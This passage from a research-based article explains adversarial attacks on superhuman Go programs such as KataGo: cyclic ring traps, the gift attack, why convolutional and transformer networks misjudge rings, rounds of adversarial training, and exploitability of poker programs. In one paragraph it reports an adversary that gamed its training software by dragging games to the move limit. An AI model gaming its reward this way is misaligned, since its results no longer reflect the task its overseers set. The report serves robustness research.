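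Deeper search clearly helped KataGo. The drop in the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance, although 50 games are too few to tell 82% from 72%. The result at ten million visits may slightly favour the adversary, because the team ran KataGo's search in 1,024 parallel threads to finish those games in a reasonable time, and more threads usually make a program weaker at a fixed number of visits. Even so, ten million visits take more than an hour per move on expensive consumer hardware, which few users would accept.

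The win rate at one million visits probably understates what an adversary could achieve. The adversary lost nine games at that setting, but in five of them it had a winning position and then let the ring escape. The team went back to the adversary's last chance to win in each of those five games and tried the recursive search instead, which predicts KataGo's replies more accurately. It found the winning move in all five. It needed to simulate only 10 visits of KataGo's search in two of the games, and 100, 10,000 and 100,000 visits in the other three. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own did not help.

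Pelrine tested how much search KataGo needs to avoid the trap. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost at about 1,600 visits to a less trained adversary, Pelrine found the last position in which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten. The fully trained adversary set deeper traps, however. In 25 sampled wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the fatal mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins against the shallower search. The team then gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

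Training the final adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but late in the curriculum every game required long searches by the victim. An earlier version trained with 4.7% of KataGo's compute won 64.6% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 7.6% won 94%. The second half of the adversary's training compute therefore added little at that setting and went largely into training against deeper searches.

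### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues next tried the adversary, without further training, on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still assumed it was playing KataGo, so it repeatedly mispredicted their moves. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. The best human players almost never beat these programs.

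The adversary may have won so rarely against other programs because they mostly lacked the weakness, or because it had learned to exploit the weakness in a way that depended on how KataGo tends to play. Games by humans support the second explanation. Pelrine studied the adversary's game records, worked out the strategy and played it without a computer's help. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and KataGo at 100,000 visits with a newer network than the one the adversary had trained against.

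The player first places a small group where the program will surround it, so that the program's stones form a ring. The player then surrounds the ring from outside and closes its last way out before the program defends. The player also has to hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. The plan doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, which is presumably why it transfers between programs more easily than the adversary did.

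Pelrine's longest series was against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program then available on the KGS online Go server. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games under normal conditions. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A top professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent. Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to win his series against KataGo by ordinary play. When Pelrine had surrounded the ring at move 141 of the nine-stone game, the encirclement still had many gaps, and the program could easily have made its stones safe or captured some of Pelrine's. It did neither, and resigned after losing the group at move 227.

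Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, independently confirmed both the passing and cyclic weaknesses.

### The adversary against a novice

Tony Wang, the study's first author and a Go novice, played two games against each adversary. According to FAR AI, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by 253.5 and 314.5. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

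The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that accurate predictions would have changed much, since the adversary also does poorly against some of KataGo's own networks, but they did not test this. The adversary's rank therefore measures how well it plays when its search models the wrong opponent, as it also did when the adversary won a few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

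## Why the networks misjudge cyclic groups

KataGo's value output typically rates a ring of stones as safe until shortly before the adversary captures it. The same network solves other life-and-death problems at a superhuman level, so rings must pose some unusual difficulty. Explanations focus on how information travels through the network, how rarely rings occur in its training games, and its training against copies of itself. All three may contribute, and experiments have only partly separated their effects.

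### Counting liberties by relay

KataGo and most other strong Go programs use convolutional networks. Each layer computes new values for every point on the board from that point and its eight neighbours. Detailed information therefore moves only one point per layer, and the network needs many layers to combine information about stones on opposite sides of the board. KataGo also has layers that summarise the whole board, but an average over the board does not show which stones are connected.

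David Wu, KataGo's main developer, thinks these networks learn to count a group's liberties by relay. At each stone, the network takes the count arriving from one side, adds the liberties next to that stone, and passes the total to the next stone. Counts travel along the group in every direction.

For example, a group might consist of four stretches of stones in a row, A–B–C–D. The stretches have 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties of their own, so the group has 4 in total.

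| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own liberties | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Count arriving from the left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Count arriving from the right | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every stretch of the row gets the right answer. If the row is bent into a square, with A as the top side, B the right, C the bottom and D the left, D connects back to A and the counts no longer stop at an end. After four steps, the count arriving at A from each direction has gone all the way round and equals 4, so the total at A is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. After eight steps the total is 1 + 8 + 8 = 17, although the opponent still has to fill only four liberties to capture the group.

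The relay works on any group that branches like a tree, because no count can return to where it started. To handle rings, the network would also have to track which stones it had already counted, which takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and these rings occur constantly in normal play.

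Small edits to positions provide the most direct evidence that rings matter. David Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and cut the ring at a point where the inner group still could not escape. The error disappeared, whether the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group. KataGo also correctly judges many groups with liberties inside them, so interior liberties alone can't explain the error.

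### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues used similar edits to find where in the network the error arises. One pair of positions came from a game between a team member and KataGo. Changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring and alters the score by at most one point. Every other group keeps its status and its liberties, and the best next move stays the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluate the two boards very differently.

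Each main layer of the network outputs 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each point on the board. Up to layer 25, the two positions produce fairly similar numbers. In layer 26, two or three channels differ across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a second pair of positions, which the team built by hand. They stood out less when the ring was safe anyway, and not at all in a control pair where the ring had a gap in both positions. Versions of KataGo later trained on ring positions also differed from the original in these channels.

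The network is therefore responding to the ring itself rather than to some other feature of the position. The analysis does not establish that the channels hold a liberty count, and the team did not test whether changing the channels' values would correct the evaluation. Wang and colleagues also caution that these channels, which are in layer 26, may not be the root cause of the error, because the differences between the original network and one trained on rings became pronounced from about layer 16, especially around layers 21 and 22.

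The relay account does not fully explain why KataGo sometimes misjudges a ring with one stone still missing. Such a ring is not a closed loop, so a relay that strictly followed connected stones would count the ring's liberties correctly. The network may treat stones as connected when their owner could easily join them, which would be sensible in ordinary positions.

### Too few rings to learn from

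David Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up in fewer than one in 1,000 games. At that rate, fewer than 57,000 of KataGo's 56.6 million training games contained such a ring. A counting method that fails only on these rings works in more than 99.9% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

Those few games would also have to cover an enormous variety of cases. Rings differ in size, number of liberties, and whether they have an eye and how big it is. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be in a race with a group outside it, where each tries to capture the other first, and either side may be able to gain time with a ko. These features can occur in almost any combination. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play produces them all the time. David Wu argues that what the network learns from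 ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to rings, so it gets even some simple cases wrong.

Convolutional networks can learn to judge rings better from more examples. KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of 1% of self-play games from ring positions, and within about two months the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically, although some kinds of ring were slower to improve. The adversary's much smaller network is also convolutional, yet it learned to evaluate games with rings more steadily than KataGo's did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the adversary's network occasionally misjudges rings too.

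In 2023 David Wu thought it more than 70% likely that the weakness came mainly from the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data, even if the relay account was wrong in its details.

### Training against an equal copy

Rings stay rare in self-play, even though attacking them wins games against KataGo and self-play is supposed to discover whatever wins. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest that an agent may explore too little when its only opponent is a copy of itself, which is equally strong and reasons the same way. The agent could then get stuck in a local equilibrium, in the informal sense that small changes to its play do not help it beat its copy but a large change would.

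To discover the attack on its own, KataGo would have to play moves in a group that its network evaluates as dead and surround a ring that its network evaluates as safe. Until the ring is nearly captured, the network estimates that the plan steadily loses points, so self-play soon stops exploring it. The opponent in self-play is a copy that misjudges these groups in the same way, so neither player exploits the other's mistakes.

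This would explain why a program can train for years without correcting the error. Tseng and colleagues did not test the idea directly, for instance by training the same network against more varied opponents.

Some evidence suggests that the error can also arise without self-play. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a convolutional network trained only on games between strong human amateurs. The adversary built to beat KataGo won most of its games against this network when they started from positions that already contained a ring. The network was only about as strong as some of KataGo's small early networks, so ordinary mistakes may account for some of its losses. But it also tended to predict the wrong owner for the ring. Large rings are rare in human games too, so scarce data could be enough to cause the error, and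 self-play would contribute by keeping the data scarce.

### A Go program without convolutions

The other programs that people have beaten with the cyclic attack also use convolutional networks, although this is only an inference for those whose code is not public. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a different architecture, a vision transformer. It divides the board into squares of two by two points, and in every layer each square can receive information directly from any other, without it having to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

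The transformer had 16 layers and was trained from scratch with KataGo's method for 563 GPU-days. It learned only from games between transformers, so it could not have picked up the error from a convolutional program. With 65,536 visits per move, its estimated rating was higher than any human has achieved, although it was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search.

The transformer also won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, FAR AI's collection of annotated games, attributes the one loss to the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening. Earlier Go programs had the same weakness, and KataGo overcame it by training on specially constructed positions. The transformer was not trained on such positions, and its new architecture did not make up for the missing data in this case either. When Ryan Li, the professional who had beaten it, agreed to avoid the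 opening in a second game, the transformer won.

Without adjustment, the adversary trained against KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer with the same number of visits by playing the cyclic attack by hand.

Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the weakness. As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a convolutional network under similar conditions. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so it is unlikely to have found a flaw specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less so as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength.

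The attack's extra training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of what it took to train the transformer. Including the adversary's earlier training, the attack used 4.7 times its target's training compute, compared with 14% for the original attack on KataGo. The experiment shows that the transformer has the weakness, but not that an attacker starting from scratch could find it with little compute.

Sixteen layers may also be too few to analyse a large ring. If so, the transformer should do much better on small boards, where there is less to analyse. But the adversary still beat it on 13-by-13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues constructed a ring on an 11-by-11 board that the transformer misjudged with 512 visits. They think a slightly deeper network is unlikely to solve the problem, but do not rule out that a much deeper one might.

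A weaker form of the relay account could still be true. A transformer can use information from anywhere on the board, but training may still lead it to add up liberties from one connected stone to the next, since this works in nearly every game. The experiment doesn't show whether scarce data or self-play is the cause, because the transformer learned by self-play and its training games presumably contained few cyclic groups.

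### Mixing both kinds of layers

Ju and colleagues compared their convolutional network with ResTNet, a network of the same depth that has seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. Both learned from the same million human games. They then took 24 positions from the original adversary's games, each with a ring already on the board, and had the adversary play 30 games from each position against each network. Its success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet.

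The networks also predicted who would own the ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. A completely wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, while a prediction of 0, which favours neither side, has an error of 1. The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, so it was often confidently wrong. ResTNet was confidently wrong much less often, but its average error was still 1.07, about the same as if it had predicted 0 every time.

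Architecture clearly affects how well a network judges rings when the training data is the same. Transformer blocks also helped with ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome may depend on a single distant stone. The network's accuracy on ladders rose from 59.15% to 80.01%. KataGo's developers gave it an input that marks stones caught in a ladder, so it does not have to learn to recognize them from scratch.

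The improvement on rings was uneven. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) list the results for each starting position in *ResTNet*, an earlier version of the same research. ResTNet did better than the convolutional network in all 24, but the adversary's success rate against it ranged from 0% to 50%. In one position the rate fell from 70% to 0%, and in another only from 20% to 17%. We would expect such variation if a network has to learn many kinds of rings more or less separately.

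ResTNet's result is weak evidence of how it would fare against an adversary trained to beat it, because the adversary it faced had trained to beat KataGo. The pure transformer also lost very few games to that adversary until the adversary had trained against it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ResTNet may be vulnerable to other kinds of attack. They also expected that self-play training could make it more robust to this one. The transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues became more vulnerable as self-play made it stronger, which is a reason to doubt that expectation.

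Even a perfect method for judging rings would leave some blind spots, because the passing attack did not depend on rings and neither does the gift attack, which the next section describes.

### Why deeper search only partly helps

Search can correct the network's evaluation if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions where the ring has been captured. In every earlier position, the same network evaluates the ring as safe. Averaging thousands of these estimates does not help, because they are all wrong in the same direction.

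The policy output makes the problem worse by giving the important moves a low probability. Suppose a capture takes six moves and the policy output gives each a probability of 10%. A search that followed these probabilities alone would reach the capture about once in a million playouts, or once in 100 million if the capture took eight moves. KataGo's search also favors moves with high estimated values, but here those estimates steer it away from the moves it needs to examine.

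KataGo can detect shorter traps more easily, but even these can require a lot of search. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which KataGo's fatal mistake came only three moves before the capture. KataGo chose a correct move in two of them with 50,000 visits and in five with 500,000. In the sixth, it still chose wrongly with a million visits but correctly with 2.5 million. It failed to avoid some of the fully trained adversary's deeper traps even with a billion visits.

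KataGo's higher win rate with deeper search may also overstate how much better it judges rings. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves without accounting for search, so its predictions become less accurate as the search gets deeper. KataGo may also form fewer rings when it searches more. Even when it wins, it may not have noticed the danger. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary had lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that a player with a large lead might have made anyway to finish the game.

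## What happened when Go programs were trained against the attacks

If KataGo misjudges rings mainly because its training games rarely contain them, adding more rings to those games should help. Training a system on the situations that make it fail is called adversarial training. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, tried it on a small scale within the program's ordinary training. Tseng and colleagues tried it more intensively, in nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. Both times, the program learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against but lost to new ones.

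### Starting self-play games from ring positions

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo played both sides of the fight over the ring and learned from the result. Go players online found other kinds of rings that the program misjudged, and Wu added these too, raising the share to a few tenths of 1%.

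The original adversary had won every game against the 2022 network when the network played without search. By May 2023, after five months of the new training, KataGo beat the adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), still without search, according to FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*. The December 2023 network never lost to it.

The adversary had not changed during those months. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 168 million steps against the May 2023 network, after which it won 188 of 400 games (47%) at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but they now formed at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

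Tseng and colleagues then trained this adversary over several months against a series of KataGo networks, switching to newer ones as they came out, and named the result the continuous adversary. Against the December 2023 network it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In nearly every game it built the same shape inside the ring. The team suspects that KataGo's new training had blocked many variants of the attack, so the adversary had to specialise in one that still worked.

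Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the original attack by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to copy this one, and succeeded against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes the winning game. Near the end, Pelrine played a move that threatened to cut off a string of stones attached to the ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. Capturing the string was valuable in itself, so a player who was not attacking the ring might have made the same move. KataGo had two more chances to save the ring and played elsewhere both times.

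In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous adversary's games to KataGo's training. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. This fix also took effect faster than the first, which had needed several hundred million training steps.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 version of the adversary against the May 2024 network. The resulting "big adversary" makes KataGo form a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had never faced more than 1,024 visits in training. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training because games against deeper searches took a lot of compute.

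| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
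| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Each adversary's share includes the compute used to train the earlier adversaries it started from. The original attack's share is 10% instead of the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

The December 2023 network already had a weakness that the continuous adversary had failed to exploit fully. The big adversary also won 35% of its games against that network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary, which had trained against networks from that period. The big adversary had needed only about a quarter as much additional training. The win rates therefore don't show that KataGo got better and then worse. Tseng and colleagues think that the continuous adversary had happened on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve in small steps. People also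 found the big attack easier. Pelrine used it to beat the December network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

### The gift attack

The gift attack involves no ring. Tseng and colleagues wanted to see whether a different starting point would lead to a different attack, so they began with an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings. After training against the December 2023 network, it won 91% of games at 512 visits, which is more than enough search for superhuman play. Its training took 6% as much compute as the network's.

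The attack depends on the rule that no move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board. It involves three points in a row at the border of the adversary's dead group. The inner point is inside the group and could become an eye. The middle point holds a KataGo stone, and the outer point touches KataGo's surrounding stones.

| | Inner point | Middle point | Outer point |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, KataGo to move | Empty | KataGo | Empty |
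| KataGo plays the inner point | KataGo | KataGo | Empty |
| The adversary plays the outer point and captures both stones | Empty | Empty | Adversary |
| KataGo retakes on the middle point | Empty | KataGo | Empty |

The last row is identical to the first, so the rule forbids KataGo's final move unless something else on the board has changed. The adversary then fills the middle point. This makes the inner point an eye, and if the group has another eye elsewhere, it is alive again. KataGo could have prevented this by playing the outer point at the start, which would have connected its stone to safety.

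Some versions of the rules forbid a repeated position only if the same player is to move. KataGo is to move in the first row and the adversary in the last, so these versions would allow KataGo to retake. Even then, KataGo would gain nothing, because the board would be the same as before and KataGo would have used its turn.

KataGo trains under several versions of the repetition rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. But Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions did not change with the version of the rule. Wu's best guess is that the network generalises too far from ordinary games, where similar shapes are fairly common but the moves usually come in a different order and the repetition rule makes no difference. Older KataGo networks misjudge the positions too, although the adversary rarely steers those networks into them.

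*Positional adversarial training* describes one game in detail. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 it offered the adversary two stones several times, at first harmlessly. After move 263 the adversary had an eye at the top of the board, so another gift there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and a similar one on the left side at move 366, which lost it the game.

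The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search finds it much more easily than it finds a threat to a ring. The gift adversary therefore does poorly against deep searches. Pelrine managed to copy the attack only when KataGo used a single visit. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones, even though Pelrine set up the right shapes.

Partway through training, the adversary also learned to exploit the training software. It prolonged games with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of games ended this way. The team first counted these games as losses for the adversary, which reduced the share to 22%, and then penalized them more heavily than any ordinary loss, which reduced it to zero.

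Wu's February 2024 update also included positions from this attack. The gift adversary then lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift adversary against that network, so the result shows only that the update stopped the existing adversary.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu kept ring positions to a tiny share of KataGo's training because the program is meant for ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some playing strength for better defence. They also wanted a method that does not need experts to write down positions, so they trained their program on whole games against the adversary.

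The team started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, the program first trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary in 18% of its games and played normal self-play games for the rest. In preliminary tests, a much larger share of adversary games had weakened the program's ordinary play, and a much smaller share had made it slower to learn to defend itself. Once the program's results levelled off, the team froze it and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most games at a chosen search depth or used up its compute budget.

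The defences were quick to train. In every round, the program learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played terribly apart from the attack. With very few visits, the program remained easy to beat in every round.

Each new version of the program also usually beat all the earlier adversaries when it had at least 16 visits. One likely reason is that its training window was large enough to keep the games from every previous round. Each successful adversary found a variant of the attack that beat both the newest version of the program and the older ones. The two sides were therefore not cycling through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors.

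All nine adversaries captured rings, but they differed mostly in the group inside the ring. The first built a small living group, and the second built a very large one. In rounds four to six, the adversary first staked out territory, then let the program come in and close the ring around a small group at its edge. The seventh and eighth adversaries used kos, and the ninth settled on a compact diamond of stones. A human can defend against all these variants about equally easily, since it is usually enough to capture the inner group before the ring is captured, but the network had to learn to defend against them more or less one at a time.

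The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final program when the program used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. In training, the adversary had faced programs using at most 512 visits. The final program had trained against the eight earlier adversaries but not the ninth, because the team did not run a tenth defence.

For a more independent test, Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries that had no contact with the intermediate versions of the program. The atari adversary started from the same early version as the gift adversary. It is named for leaving many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. The stalling adversary started from the original cyclic adversary and passes on its first few turns. In one game on FAR AI's page *Iterated adversarial training*, it places its first stone on move 9.

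| Adversary | Visits of the final program | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

Both new adversaries also attacked rings. The atari adversary leads the program to form a ring with several bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally an excellent connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner takes the other. After surrounding the ring, the adversary plays in one of the gaps. The program makes the normal reply, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. The program could have saved the ring by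 capturing any of several stones the adversary had left in atari.

The program's good results at 4,096 visits are harder to interpret. The program did improve against these two adversaries, since the original adversary had won 97% of its games against the undefended network at that depth. But the ninth adversary shows that an attack can succeed at high visits, so the other two failed because they had not found one. Tseng and colleagues could not predict which training runs would produce attacks that hold up against deeper search. The original adversary had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly. Another adversary, which the team started from KataGo's own weights, had a flat win rate for 50 million steps.

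The defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final program.

### Why the repairs did not add up to a general defence

The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days of training, and the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, or 18 times as much. This ratio does not show an advantage for the defender, who in this procedure needs the compute for both because adversarial training needs attacks to train on. An outside attacker needs only one attack that works. The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, including training for the early version it started from.

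The exact ratio of attack to defence compute is not very informative, because it depends on when the team stopped each run and some of the attack training was inefficient. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack 1,195, but the team later estimated that a better sequence of opponents would have saved about 420 GPU-days of the attack training. By contrast, the team stopped training the eighth adversary early, when it had reached only 16 visits, so it was probably a poor opponent for the program to learn from.

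Attacks came to require more compute, as *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the research, concludes. Including compute inherited from earlier adversaries, the original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, the continuous adversary 4,476 and the ninth adversary 7,337. The increase is much smaller for an attacker who can start from an existing adversary. The big adversary needed 293 additional GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the KataGo network it beat. At shallow search depths, the defended program was not clearly harder to attack. The atari adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, fewer than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended network.

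Rings vary greatly, which helps explain why one repair does so little against the next attack. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that an adversary gains little from finding a second weakness once it has found one that wins. Its games therefore contain only a few of the kinds of ring that the program misjudges. Training on those games corrects those few, and the next adversary can exploit others.

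Tseng and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary player who took over at the critical moment would avoid the loss. Every repaired program failed this test, because amateurs can defend against all of these attacks almost every time. The team also measured how much extra search the program needed to beat the adversaries, compared with a copy of itself that searched to a fixed depth. It needed more to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its copy, although the gift, atari and stalling adversaries were easier to stop with extra search.

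Adversarial training could still work. Defending against a fixed attack takes so little compute that Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of them might be sufficient, if researchers could find varied attacks with far less compute. They also suggest training against a population of strategies, or letting the victim keep learning while an attacker trains against it. The latter would be a considerable change, because in the experiments described so far the victim never learned from an adversary's games while that adversary was still training.

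### KataGo since 2024

The newest KataGo network with published results against cyclic attacks appears to be from May 2024. It was not KataGo's strongest even that month, because a larger type of network had just come out. Tseng and colleagues would have had to adapt their software to attack the larger type.

KataGo has changed a great deal since then. According to its training website, the project began using a much larger network for self-play in April 2026 and uploaded its first transformers to the main training run on August 25. The website now lists a transformer as its highest-rated network. The website's updates do not mention cyclic attacks, and neither do the release notes from May 2026 (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026) or the five earlier sets, which go back to April 2025.

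A KataGo setting from October 2025 deals with blind spots in general. If a user analysing a game steps forward through a line of play until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, the setting makes KataGo much more likely to take that move into account when the user returns to the earlier position. The setting is off by default, and it relies on the user already suspecting where the mistake is.

The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to a cyclic attack, so the switch to transformers does not by itself suggest that the weakness has gone. But that network received only a small fraction of the training that KataGo's networks did, and its training games had no added ring positions. KataGo's current networks may well defend better, but the published evidence does not settle whether a newly trained adversary could still beat them.

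## How exploitable self-play agents are in other games

KataGo's flaw may not be typical of self-play agents. It depends on large rings of stones, and few other games have anything similar, so it is weak evidence about other programs. Better evidence comes from games where researchers have computed an exact best response to an agent or trained one against a frozen copy, and from games where outsiders found repeatable ways to win.

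### Poker

Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h). Before the cards are dealt, one player must bet a big blind and the other must bet half as much. A player who folds every hand loses a whole big blind half the time and half of one otherwise, an average of 750 mBB/h. These figures convert poorly to the scale from 0 to 0.5, where 0.5 would mean losing the entire stack on every hand. With a stack of 200 big blinds, always folding would score about 0.002.

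In two-player limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, computing an exact best response became practical in 2011. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), Johanson, Waugh and colleagues found that leading programs lost roughly 135 to 420 mBB/h to a best response. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues presented Cepheus, which loses less than 1 mBB/h to a best response. At that rate, a lifetime of play would be too short to show reliably that the best response was ahead.

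Cepheus used a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play in which both sides go through the game repeatedly and, at every decision, shift toward the actions that would have done better so far. As in fictitious play, the average of their strategies converges to an equilibrium. The calculation took over 900 CPU-years, and the strategy takes up 11 terabytes.

No-limit hold'em is far too large for this. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore built a simple opponent called local best response, which can ask the program how it would play any hand. It starts by treating all hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each action, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the program's own action probabilities. It then estimates the gain from each possible bet a, assuming that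 nobody bets again:

gain = f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)]

Here P is the money in the pot, c is the amount needed to stay in the hand, f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the chance of winning if it doesn't. The opponent looks only one action ahead, so a full best response could win more.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition and one experimental program. The first column of results below is for an opponent that only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds, and the second is for one that could bet from the start. Both opponents considered 56 bet sizes.

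| Program | Winnings when it waits (mBB/h) | Winnings when it bets from the start (mBB/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 | 619 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,675 | 574 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 3,763 | 763 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 | 2,429 |
| Experimental program | 2,403 | 1,607 |

Each competition program lost more than four times as much to local best response as it would have by folding every hand. Yet the three best programs of 2016 had finished within 24 mBB/h of one another in their matches. Slumbot had also beaten Act1 in direct play, although local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

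Competition programs solve a smaller version of the game, in which similar hands count as the same and only a few bet sizes exist. During play, they treat any other bet size as the nearest one in that version. The experimental program distinguished all hands, but its simplified game included only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. An exact best response limited to those actions won 90 mBB/h from it, while local best response won 2,403 mBB/h by using other bet sizes. The program was therefore close to equilibrium in the simplified game but far from it in the full game. KataGo has a similar weakness around rings, though it plays superbly in positions like those from its training.

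The poker program DeepStack recalculates its strategy during play instead of looking it up. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues report in *DeepStack* (2017) that local best response lost money against it in every setting they tried. This is an improvement over the earlier programs, but it doesn't put an upper bound on DeepStack's exploitability. Local best response also lost 536 mBB/h to the experimental program when restricted to that program's own bet sizes, even though a better opponent under the same restriction won 90 mBB/h.

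### Mid-sized games with exact measurements

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote software that computes exact best responses in five games. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and of Hex, a game of connecting opposite edges, on 3-by-3 boards where players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has 6 million to 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of these games are the largest of their kind whose exploitability could be computed exactly on a reasonable budget.

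Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning methods over about 7,000 training runs. The strongest were three ordinary policy gradient methods, which play against themselves and raise the probability of actions that led to good results. All three also include regularisation, a penalty or bonus that keeps the policy from becoming too one-sided. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next policy π by maximising

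E[q(a)] − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, πₜ)

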